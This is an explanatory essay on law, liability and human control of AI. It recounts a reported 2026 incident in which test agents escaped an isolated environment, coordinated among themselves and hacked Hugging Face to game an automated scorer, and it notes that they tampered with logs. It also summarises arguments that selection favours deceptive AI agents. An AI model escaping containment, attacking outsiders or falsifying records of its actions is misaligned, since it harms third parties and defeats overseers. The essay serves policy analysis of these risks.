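# Can regulation and liability keep humans in control of autonomous technology?

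## What does losing control of machines mean, and what can law do about it?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a human directing each step. Self-driving cars and AI agents are both examples. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, describes agents as software that carries out tasks in the real world to reach specific goals. People have worried about losing control of such machines for about as long as computers have existed. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good all raised the concern. Companies now sell agents that write software and use the internet on their own, and lawmakers have to decide how careful those companies must be.

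The phrase "autonomous technology" can also describe technology as a whole. On this view, inventions follow one another by their own logic, competition obliges everyone to adopt them, and no voter, government or engineer can decline. Neither meaning implies the other. No car in 1970 drove itself, yet a commuter in a city built around roads had little choice about owning one. A modern lift runs without an operator, but nobody thinks lifts are beyond human choice. The practical question for a single machine is who can stop it, while for technology as a whole it is whether anyone can still choose something different. Losing that choice can also lead to losing control of a machine, if competition pushes companies to release agents faster than they learn to supervise them.

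### What counts as loss of control

The most widely backed definition comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Under this definition, loss of control means that one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Because of the second condition, a system that misbehaves badly until somebody switches it off does not qualify.

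Humans lose control of a machine only when three conditions hold at once. The first is capability, meaning the system can hide what it is doing from its overseers, plan and act over long periods, and evade attempts to control it. The second is propensity, a tendency to use those abilities against human control. A person might instruct a system to do so, but the more common worry is misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what developers, users or society intended. Misalignment doesn't require anything like malice. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

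The remaining condition is opportunity, which depends on how critical the surrounding systems are (a power grid or a bank, for example), what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. Legislators can regulate opportunity more directly than the other two conditions, because they can restrict which programs hold the passwords to a power grid but can't give a model the right goals by statute.

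The definition covers what Bengio and colleagues call active loss of control. They distinguish this from passive loss, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that their control weakens even though no system has resisted them. An active loss may be sudden, but a passive one almost has to be gradual. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises an argument by Kulveit and colleagues that economies, cultures and states could each gradually drift away from human preferences until people can no longer meaningfully influence outcomes. The difference between sudden and gradual loss matters to lawyers because a sudden loss is an event with a date and a company to question, whereas a gradual one may have neither.

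Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible. Others think such catastrophes are implausible, either because AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. These expectations are hard to test in advance, so legislators who wait for experts to agree may wait a long time.

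Chin and colleagues object instead that people who write about losing control seldom say what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, control comes in degrees and always belongs to someone in particular. A company can lose control of its servers for a weekend without humanity as a whole losing any control, and something similar happened in July 2026.

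### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

That summer OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was measuring how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks in which a model must find a weakness in a program and use it to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI runs such tests to learn what safeguards a model needs before release. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as highly isolated and said it had left off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. Two models were involved: the commercial product GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The research model did most of what followed.

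On 8 July, agents running on these models escaped the test environment and reached the public internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026), drawing on Hugging Face's analysis, reported that the attack involved 17,600 separate actions, most of which failed. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July. They found that 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and that 700 of those agents went on to join the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

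Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI at first believed that they were after the test's solutions. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents had worked out, within hours of finding one another, how to produce an answer to any task. In their view, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that it would accept those answers as honestly obtained. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the scorer in use did not check for what the agents were trying to fake, so the campaign earned them no extra marks.

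Hugging Face, the victim, detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its automated monitoring flagged the activity, and according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* it cut off access on 13 July, after the agents had been active inside its systems for about two and a half days. On 16 July it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system, but it did not know whose. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was safe. An alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents only on 19 July. They connected the agents to the attack on 20 July, and the company said so publicly on 21 July.

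Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) identified two of the earlier chances OpenAI had missed. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents on the internet when they should not have been. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that the leaders who dealt with an outage in early July did not understand that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered.

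The agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories and took passwords and some internal data. The affected material included five customer datasets. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, public datasets or published software. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's analysis, said that every destructive command the agents sent to its cloud systems was a simulated run, which changes nothing. Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and call in outside forensic specialists.

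By late September, the July break-in looked less like an isolated case. OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations of misbehaviour by its models, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), though it still ranked Hugging Face as the most severe case. It had also found 53 instances of agents posting users' images to image-hosting sites at unlisted links. Australia's government announced that in June agents had broken into an agency holding data from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government about the attack on 10 September.

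*Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Kahn and Nolan, 2026) describes other cases that came to light only because outsiders investigated. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, identified attacks on more Australian government sites, a platform for American public data and a university's digital library. It found strong evidence of such activity as early as March, and signs of it until at least 16 September, a month after OpenAI had announced stricter controls. The agents were doing ordinary data retrieval, and turned to hacking when public web pages did not provide what they needed. This weakens the most reassuring explanation of what happened in July, that models misbehaved because somebody had asked them to practise attacks.

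### Why July 2026 was not loss of control

The incident met the first half of the definition for a time, because from 8 July until at least 19 July agents did things that nobody had authorised and that their maker did not know about. It never met the second half, because Hugging Face shut the agents out within days and OpenAI could switch them off once it looked. By 23 July OpenAI had reported shutting down all work with the research model's family; it found one leftover version and shut that down on 29 July. Kahn and Nolan report that OpenAI paused key parts of its training for two weeks. The pause was a real setback for a company competing with others, but it fell far short of making control "extremely costly" to regain.

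The three conditions were met to different degrees. The agents had ample opportunity, and they were more capable than the experts had expected. In February Bengio and colleagues had judged that AI agents could not yet operate autonomously for as long as loss of control would require, and that the worrying behaviours had appeared only in laboratories, in rudimentary form. Five months later, agents kept up a campaign against a real company for several days. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew of on 5 and 6 July, but the agents were online through another on 8 July. The agents could not, however, carry on once people had understood the problem and moved to stop them.

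Propensity is harder to judge. The agents concealed things and tampered with logs of their own actions, but they did so to deceive a scoring program and get a test result. Calling this a drive to escape human control would be a stretch. Whatever its purpose, the tampering would also have misled a human supervisor who relied on those logs.

Under the definition that Chin and colleagues prefer, however, Hugging Face and OpenAI each lost a modest amount of control and then recovered it. For a weekend, Hugging Face could not keep private data private. OpenAI could not run its own test as planned.

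### Why law comes into it, and in what forms

Economists call what happened to Hugging Face an externality, a cost that an activity imposes on people who have no say in it and are not compensated. Hugging Face had no say in the test, its safeguards, or the decision in June to let it continue. It will bear its own repair bill unless OpenAI volunteers to pay or someone compels it to.

Suppose that a week of extra checks costs a developer $1 million, saves it $200,000 in expected losses, and saves outsiders $3 million. A developer that counts only its own money will skip the checks, even though they save far more in total than they cost. Bengio and colleagues see this pattern in many potential harms from AI, and add that competition makes it worse, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. Opponents of regulation can fairly reply that outsiders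 also benefit from medicines, software and security knowledge that a developer cannot fully charge for, so a rule based only on the harm to outsiders will stop some work that should go ahead.

The law has three kinds of rule that can change what a developer stands to gain or lose. It can forbid an activity. It can limit the activity by requiring a licence, an inspection or a person with the power to stop it, for example. Or it can use incentives, such as taxes, subsidies or the duty to pay for harm, which leave the decision with the developer but change what each option costs or earns.

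A ban on testing models for hacking ability with their safeguards off would have prevented the incident in the July test, but it would also have deprived OpenAI of the knowledge it uses to design safeguards. A limit might have permitted the test on condition that staff stop it at the first sign of agents where they should not be, and that the company warn any victim within days, whereas Australia waited about three months for a warning. An incentive would have left every detail to OpenAI and made it pay for any damage.

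Limits can also block legitimate users. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' built-in restrictions blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company had to switch to a model it could run on its own machines. The providers had chosen those restrictions themselves, but a legal rule drawn the same way would have the same flaw.

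Rules also differ in timing. Regulation applies before harm occurs. An authority sets precautions, and a company that ignores them is in breach even if nothing goes wrong. Liability applies afterwards, when an injured party sues and a court orders the company to pay, although the prospect of paying can make a company careful from the start. To regulate well, an authority must know in advance which precautions are worth having. This is hard when, as Bengio and colleagues point out, AI capabilities improve from month to month, major laws take years, and developers keep much of the relevant information to themselves.

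Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company that knows the system best, so the authorities have less to do. But it places a greater burden on victims, who have to discover the harm, trace it to someone and hope that party can pay. Even Hugging Face, a technology company with its own security team, did not know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI made contact and the two compared evidence. A victim with less technical expertise, such as a university library, would probably find this harder. Compensation after the event also requires working courts and a defendant still in charge of its machines, and the worst cases of loss of control would leave neither.

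## Is machine dominance inevitable?

Law can prevent a loss of control only if the outcome is still open, and some people think it isn't. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. On the strongest version of this view, a statute about AI might delay or hasten machine dominance over humans but could not prevent it.

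The prediction that machines will dominate combines three claims: someone will invent machines that can do nearly everything people do, companies and governments everywhere will then use them, and this wide use will end human control. If each claim had a 90% chance of coming true once the ones before it had, the prediction would have about a 73% chance of coming true, which is alarming but well short of inevitable. The claims also rest on different evidence, and some writers who argue strongly for one reject another.

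### Will somebody invent it?

The economist Heilbroner (1967) made the classic case for a fixed order of invention in *Do Machines Make History*. Karl Marx had written that the hand-mill gives a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill one with industrial capitalists. Heilbroner asked whether the steam-mill had to follow the hand-mill, and thought it did. Different people often make the same discovery at about the same time. Most advances are small steps from what already exists, and nobody in 1700 tried to extract power from the atom. Scientists can often say, in broad terms, what technology will be able to do in 25 or 50 years.

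Heilbroner argued that knowledge and manufacturing skill limit what any age can build. Hero of Alexandria made a toy steam engine in antiquity, but a profitable engine needed large iron cylinders with pistons that fitted them. Making these required a metalworking industry, which in turn required a lot of capital that took a long time to accumulate. Heilbroner said these points made his argument plausible but were far from proof.

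Later writers have mostly argued from simultaneous invention. Kelly (2010) reasoned that if history were replayed, much the same inventions would appear in much the same order. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the entire economy, apply the idea to AI in *The future of AI is already written*. They note that Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The three founders infer from the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. They compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but not stop from running down into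 a valley.

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable. People would have had telephones without Bell. But simultaneous invention is weaker evidence that an invention will arrive whatever a society does, because the rival inventors usually belonged to the same society. Bell and his rival Elisha Gray both worked in the United States, under the same patent law, after the telegraph had made electrical communication profitable.

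Societies that developed apart provide a better test. Barnett and colleagues note that the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separate for more than 10,000 years when they met, yet both had irrigation, currency, the concept of zero and professional armies. Drago, the co-founder of another AI company, replies in *Technocalvinism* that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. Drago adds that no evidence could prove determinists wrong if they answer every such case by saying that the technology would have spread eventually.

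*technological inevitability* (2008) cites the water mill in the ancient world and the Betamax video cassette as other examples of technologies that were never fully developed. Like the Aztec wheel, both were still invented, so these cases are weak evidence against the claim that people will invent what they can, but stronger evidence against the claim that everyone will then use it.

Events have partly settled whether autonomous AI would be invented, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 chose their own steps for days. The timing of further advances is still open. Drago stresses that people invested money and effort in AI long before it was profitable. Google published the design behind today's language models when secrecy would have made it more money, and OpenAI began as a non-profit funded by donors who expected no return. Drago thinks such decisions brought general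 AI decades closer. If so, other decisions could have kept it decades away, and could still slow what comes next. Barnett and colleagues concede that delay may be possible, but think it would be a mistake because full automation could bring medical cures that greatly extend billions of lives.

### Will everyone have to use it?

Jacques Ellul, a French professor, made the bleakest case for inevitability in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954 and in English in 1964. Ellul's subject was "technique", meaning every method people have rationally developed for efficiency, in advertising and administration as much as in engineering. He argued that when one method is measurably more efficient than another, nobody really chooses between them, because a manager who refuses the efficient one will fail. New methods also create problems that require more methods, as cars created a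 need for traffic control, so technique grows without anyone directing it.

The historian Lynn White wrote that technology appears to Ellul as "a demonic force that is completely out of hand". But in a foreword to the American edition, Ellul wrote that the trends would become inevitable if people gave up responsibility for their own values and did not even consider resisting.

Ellul said little about what happens to a society that prefers a less efficient method. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, now at Google DeepMind, supplied a mechanism in the 2015 article *On Technological Determinism*. Countries and companies try many combinations of tools and institutions, for good reasons and bad. Some combinations happen to produce more wealth or military power. Their adopters can then conquer or outsell their neighbours, who must copy them or lose ground. As this repeats, the powerful combinations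 spread everywhere, including to places where most people would have preferred something else.

Japan's history fits this pattern. Its rulers kept foreign contact to a minimum for about two centuries. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had rebuilt its army and industry on Western lines.

The mechanism works on a large scale and over long periods. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how economic and military competition limits the overall outcome even if everyone is free, for a while, to make uncompetitive choices. This helps to explain why scholars keep disagreeing. Those who see people making choices in one factory over five years and those who see convergence across continents over five centuries can both be right. What wins a competition also depends on the rules in force. A factory that dumps waste in a river undercuts its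 rivals until a government starts to fine it. The mechanism is therefore a reason to doubt a rule that binds only one country, but not rules in general.

Barnett and colleagues apply the competitive argument to work, noting that a person with a vacuum cleaner can clean one room at a time, but a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with no person present. They infer that AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that assists them, and that any country refusing to use it will fall far behind. They don't see the best-known cases of restraint as counterexamples. In their account, countries could limit nuclear power because coal and gas did the same job, and human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They add that nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them.

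The availability of substitutes is a fair explanation of why some restraint requires little sacrifice. But nuclear weapons are better evidence that invention is inevitable than that adoption is. Most states have none, and no state has used one in war since 1945.

Drago objects that the reasoning is circular, because any technology that people gave up is classed as lacking a decisive advantage, so the rule never fails. Drago's counterexample is renewable energy, which governments and investors supported through years when it could not compete, and which now competes with fossil fuels on cost. This seriously weakens Ellul's view, because today's most efficient method may owe its position to past funding. Drago wants the same support for AI tools that make workers more productive, and wants it soon, because people who have lost their jobs to automation cannot pay for such tools.

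The comparison with solar panels may not hold. Solar panels succeeded by becoming cheap, and nobody had to give up electricity to use them. Keeping a person in the process may always require extra wages and time. If so, tools for workers would need either permanent support or customers who value having a person involved.

Efficiency has not always decided such contests. The sociologist MacKenzie, citing the historian Marc Bloch, notes that feudal lords tried to suppress hand mills because they could extract dues more easily at central water mills. This partly reverses Marx's example, since the lords chose the mill. Heilbroner had already allowed for influence in both directions between technology and society. The system of interchangeable parts failed to take root in France and England, where it first appeared, and succeeded in the United States mainly because of government support and expensive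 labour. Heilbroner settled for a "soft determinism", in which technology limits what forms a society can take but does not determine its politics.

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner offered a different explanation of why technology looks unstoppable. He described drift, in which many people each approve a small change for their own reasons, without anyone considering the total, and produce results that no one chose. People then adjust their goals to suit the means they have, which Winner called reverse adaptation. For example, a school that buys software for marking multiple-choice tests may come to care most about what those tests can measure.

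If Winner is right that people adopt much technology without being forced to, the claim that they must adopt it loses much of its support. The Hugging Face incident is a small example, since no rival forced OpenAI's staff to let the test continue after the alarm in June. Such drift is not very comforting, though, because no one is in charge of undoing a result that came about without a decision.

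The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will spread widely, but slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and changing organisations to use those products, which is slow. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take similarly long, especially where mistakes can kill. *Understanding AI as a social technology* compares their position with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, and finds that the two disagree about how soon AI will have widespread consequences and whether those will include super-intelligent AI with its own agenda.

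Slow adoption would give lawmakers time, which they lack most. But the comparison with electricity is weakest for software agents, because a company can install them without altering its buildings. Slow adoption also does little to protect organizations that have not adopted the technology. The agents attacked Hugging Face even though it had not adopted OpenAI's research model.

*Water Above the Ocean* accepts that technology largely shapes society but argues that the route still matters. In response to the image of the stream, it notes that much water sits in lakes and glaciers, some of it for a million years. Its main example is the end of British rule. America, India, Canada and Australia were all going to become independent eventually. Canada and Australia did so slowly and calmly, while in India hundreds of thousands of people died and millions lost their homes. The essay also expects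 self-driving cars to save millions of lives, and it argues that a campaign to hold them back would mainly result in more deaths.

### Would wide use end human control?

Barnett and colleagues do not claim that full automation would lead to machine dominance. They expect it to make people healthier and far richer, and they think we should welcome it. Another contribution to the same debate, *human agency at stake*, agrees that automation is inevitable but denies that its inevitability is what curtails human agency. The claim that automation leads to dominance therefore needs a further argument. One such argument concerns which AI systems spread, and another concerns what happens to institutions that no longer need people.

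Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from the observation that natural selection can occur outside biology. It requires individuals that differ, later versions that resemble earlier ones, and variants that spread at different rates. AI agents meet these conditions because companies adapt them to different jobs, developers build new versions from old ones, and customers copy whatever succeeds.

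Some traits that help an agent spread are bad for people. An agent told to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, and will sometimes earn more. An agent that a company has built into its daily operations is harder to switch off than one that stands alone. An agent that only seems useful will sell as well as a useful one if buyers can't tell the difference. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, without assuming that the agent intends anything.

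Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, a general formula for how a trait's average changes in a population. When copies are faithful, it reduces to:

change in average trait = covariance of trait and copying rate ÷ average copying rate

Suppose that 10% of agents cut legal corners, and that each of them leaves 1.2 copies for every copy a careful agent leaves. The covariance between cutting corners and copying rate is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018, and the average copying rate is 1.02, so in one generation the corner-cutters' share rises by 0.018 / 1.02, or about 1.8 percentage points, to 11.8%. If nothing changes, they become a majority after 13 generations, even though no company wanted that and no agent was trying to multiply.

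Meanwhile, people supervise AI agents less. In an example from Hendrycks, a company's agent writes successful advertisements for a year from detailed instructions. The company then finds it more efficient to ask for a whole campaign and leave the details to the agent. Open-ended tasks like this lead companies to give agents bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Firms that keep checking every step have expenses that their rivals avoid. The pressure to give up control is worst in war. A government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its autonomous weapons, but expects certain defeat without them, may well accept the risk.

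The arithmetic is sound, but it does not establish that agents that cut corners will leave more copies than careful ones. If fines and lost customers reduce the corner-cutters to 0.9 copies for every one that a careful agent leaves, their share shrinks under the same equation. People have steered selection before, turning wolves into dogs by choosing which animals to keep. Hendrycks largely agrees. He recommends regulation and says that unprecedented coordination could prevent the competition that drives the process, so the argument is about what will happen if nobody intervenes.

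Hendrycks has a good answer to anyone who trusts customers to keep humans in control by choosing safe agents, which is that people can select only for what they can observe. Volkswagen fitted its cars with software that changed how the engine ran during official emissions tests, so they polluted more on the road than in the tests. In 2026 OpenAI's agents tampered with logs to get a better score.

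Narayanan and Kapoor think people will mostly check AI systems. They expect businesses to limit what the systems can reach, audit and monitor them, and move workers into supervising them, because a badly controlled system costs its owner money. Their point that a capable system gains power only when people give it access is the most direct reply to Hendrycks. The events of July 2026 only partly support that point. People did stop the agents, but OpenAI had never meant to give them internet access.

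Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of control that good supervision of each AI system would not prevent, because each may be doing what its owner asked. In their account, institutions serve people partly because of explicit pressure, such as voting, strikes and boycotts, and partly because institutions need people. About 60% of American national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

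AI could gradually remove institutions' need for people. Companies that replace workers would undercut those that don't, so wages would become a smaller part of the economy and ordinary people's wants would influence it less. The government would come to rely on taxes from AI businesses and automate its offices, police and army. People would still vote, but the government could ignore them at much less risk to itself than before. Ideologies that ruin their followers have tended to die out with them, but one that AI systems spread would not depend on living followers in the same way.

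Kulveit and colleagues doubt that healthy institutions would rescue failing ones, because the failing ones can also influence the healthy ones. AI companies can use their profits to lobby governments and shape public opinion. If the state supports everyone who has lost work, it replaces their income but also gains power over them. The result might be relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have little say in decisions. It might also be absolute disempowerment, in which AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

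The best historical evidence concerns rentier states, countries whose governments are funded by oil or similar income and so depend less on their citizens. These governments tend to be less responsive to their people. *Water Above the Ocean* draws the same lesson and concludes that citizens whose labour nobody needs would depend on their rulers' kindness.

The evidence is only suggestive. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners in most rich countries do no paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Both examples suggest that once people have secured rights, those rights can outlast the economic conditions that helped produce them. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that Norway still needs workers and soldiers, and that pensioners live among people who work. No one has seen a state that doesn't need people to work or fight, so their argument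 is hard to confirm or refute.

*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. That progress might be interrupted. Workers who lose their jobs keep their votes and could use them to restrict AI while governments still have reason to listen. They also buy less, including from companies that use AI. These pressures would have to slow AI early, before the loss of income led to a loss of political power.

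Kulveit and colleagues say it is currently possible to intervene. Their proposals include compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI systems may own, and taxes on the revenue they generate. They expect rules that limit AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because each gives up some of the value AI could produce, and the more value a rule gives up, the more reason companies and countries have to evade it. A stopgap can still be very valuable if people use the time to build institutions that will serve them even when they are no longer needed.

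## How do early choices limit later ones?

How much time a stopgap provides depends on how soon today's choices become hard to undo. Economists call it path dependence when earlier choices change the cost or availability of later ones. Lock-in is the extreme case, in which one technology is so far ahead that no user would gain by switching alone, even if everyone would gain by switching together.

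Which side of the road people drive on is a simple example. On an island where cars have just arrived, nobody minds much which side they use. Once most drivers happen to keep left, the rest have to do the same, and paying a few to keep right would only cause crashes.

### A model of two competing technologies

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gave this idea its standard mathematical form. The *Economic Journal* published a version in 1989. The paper concerns technologies that become more valuable as more people adopt them, a property economists call increasing returns. For example, makers learn from early users' complaints, and more shops stock spare parts. The opposite happens with hydroelectric dams. Builders take the best sites first, so each new dam costs more, which lets other sources of power keep a share of the market.

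In the model, technologies A and B compete to replace an obsolete one. Users arrive one at a time in random order, choose whichever is worth more to them at that moment, and keep it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds a fixed amount to its value. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* derives the condition under which a user who prefers B will choose A anyway:

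A's lead in adopters > the user's preference for B ÷ the value each adopter adds

Suppose some users prefer technology A by 2 units, others prefer B by the same margin, and each adopter adds 0.1 units to a technology's value for later users. New users choose the technology they like less once it leads by more than 2 / 0.1 = 20 adopters. Until then, the lead rises or falls by one with each arrival, like the score in a coin-tossing game. It eventually passes 20 one way or the other, after 441 arrivals on average, and every later user makes the same choice. Nobody can say beforehand which technology will win, even with perfect knowledge of what users like.

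| A's lead | Chance that A wins if nobody intervenes | Subsidy needed to win back a user who prefers B | Total subsidy needed to make A and B level again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | none | none |
| 10 | 74% | none | 25.5 |
| 30 | 100% | 1 | 106.5 |
| 100 | 100% | 8 | 705 |

When A leads by 30, adoption has made it worth 3 units more than B, so a user who prefers B by 2 units needs a subsidy of just over 1 to choose it. Attracting only the users who prefer B stops the lead from growing. To shrink it, a government must also attract users who prefer A, who at that point need 5 units each. The last column assumes that the government offers every newcomer enough to choose B until the two technologies are level.

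Steering the choice of technology is therefore cheapest early, and Arthur advised any government with a clear favourite to support it from the outset. Later on, a small subsidy changes nothing, while a large one may switch the whole market to the other technology. Proposals to favour safer AI designs now, before one design dominates, rest on the same reasoning. But Arthur also recognised that it is hard to have a clear favourite, because governments often can't tell what a technology will eventually be worth, and developing many of them to find out is expensive.

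In *Path Dependence*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) object that real buyers and sellers are not so short-sighted. They take another of Arthur's examples, in which A is worth 10 to its first user and B is worth 4, but B gains three times as much from each adoption. With 100 adopters, B would be worth 34 and A 20, yet each newcomer who looks only at today's values chooses A. A company that owned B could profit by paying the first 20 users to take it, at a total cost of about 63 units. From then on, B would be the more valuable product and the company could charge for it. Buyers can look ahead too, as they did when they bought CD players in the 1980s.

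This argument is strong when the better technology is better for its buyers, but weaker for safety. If B's advantage is that it is less likely to harm outsiders, buyers have little reason to pay extra for it, so its owner can't recover the cost of the early discounts. Liebowitz and Margolis also limit their optimism to markets. They accept that bad institutions can last when the people who would gain from a change can't make a binding deal with those in power.

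### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that acting early means acting before anyone can predict a technology's social consequences. By the time people discover the harmful ones, the technology is often so much a part of the economy that they can hardly control it. Collingridge called this the dilemma of control and wrote that "[w]hen change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018).

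In Arthur's model, a government could tip the contest for very little at a lead of 0, but if it can't tell which technology is safer, it is as likely to favor the wrong one as the right one. If it learns which is safer only at a lead of 100, it will choose correctly but have to spend 705. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the later difficulty to groups with an interest in the technology, which grow up around it and obstruct control. The real cost may therefore be higher than 705, because Arthur's model leaves out this political opposition.

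The dilemma is less severe when people learn about a technology faster than they come to depend on it. Testing and accident reporting speed up learning, and governments can sometimes slow dependence, which is one reason to value waiting.

Liebowitz and Margolis would not count most cases of this kind as market failures, because they reserve that criticism for mistakes that somebody could feasibly have avoided. They consider a choice that people regret, but could not have known to be wrong, unfortunate but not inefficient. That distinction is fair for judging how well markets work, but a lawmaker is trying to limit damage, and an unforeseeable mistake can do as much damage as a foreseeable one. The possibility of such mistakes is a reason to keep an alternative in working order, even when the leading technology seems better.

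### Keyboards, video recorders and reactors

The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous alleged case of lock-in to an inferior technology. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, describes how Christopher Sholes rearranged the letters of an early typewriter because its metal arms jammed when a typist struck them in quick succession. The gunmaker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873, but sales were poor, and at the start of the 1880s the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rivals soon built typewriters that didn't jam. Some had an "Ideal" keyboard, with a main row of ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these jam-free machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

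David attributes QWERTY's dominance to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was adapted from the start to Remington's keyboard. A typewriter was worth little to an employer without a typist who knew its layout. As employers bought more QWERTY machines, more typists had reason to learn the layout, which in turn gave more employers reason to buy QWERTY. Typists found it hard to relearn, but manufacturers could rearrange the keys cheaply, so manufacturers changed their machines to suit the typists.

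David also argued that the industry had settled on the wrong system. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s on a keyboard that August Dvorak had patented in 1932. According to the Navy, typists who switched to it sped up enough to repay the cost of retraining within ten days of returning to full-time work.

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak's design. Their 1996 article in Reason, *Typing Errors*, describes the faults of a Navy study that favored Dvorak's. In that study, the 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak's keyboard became 75% faster, while the 18 who had more training on QWERTY became only 28% faster. But the Navy measured the Dvorak group from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four. The difference in starting points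 alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak was also the Navy's top expert on such studies, reportedly ran this one, and owned the patent on the keyboard.

David replied in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999), but the claim that retraining typists paid for itself in ten days is hard to believe for another reason. David had pointed out that employers seldom pay to teach skills that workers can take to another job. If employers could recover the cost in ten days, however, few typists would have left too soon, and large offices would have rushed to retrain them. David's history explains well why rival manufacturers converged on one keyboard, but it does not show that typists lost much as a result.

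Video recorders are weaker evidence for lock-in. Sony's Beta format had a two-year head start on VHS and still lost. Liebowitz and Margolis explain that Sony had chosen a small cassette that at first recorded for only an hour, too short for a film, and that VHS stayed ahead on recording time. Broadcasters cared more about editing and seldom swapped tapes with households, so they standardised on Beta. The economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested for lock-in in the laboratory and in 2009 reported no case in which people stayed with an inferior product, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). That result counts against the idea that an early lead is enough. But a laboratory market can't easily reproduce an industry full of people with years of training, which was central to David's account.

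Nuclear reactors are a more relevant test than any of these examples, because they last for decades and can harm people who never chose them. Most commercial reactors use ordinary water ("light water") to cool the core. The economist Robin Cowan argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990) that this owed a great deal to the US Navy, which wanted a compact reactor for submarines and backed light water. The first full-scale civilian nuclear power station in the United States, opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957, used a reactor that came out of the naval programme. American manufacturers then had more experience with light water than with the alternatives, and each new order added to that experience.

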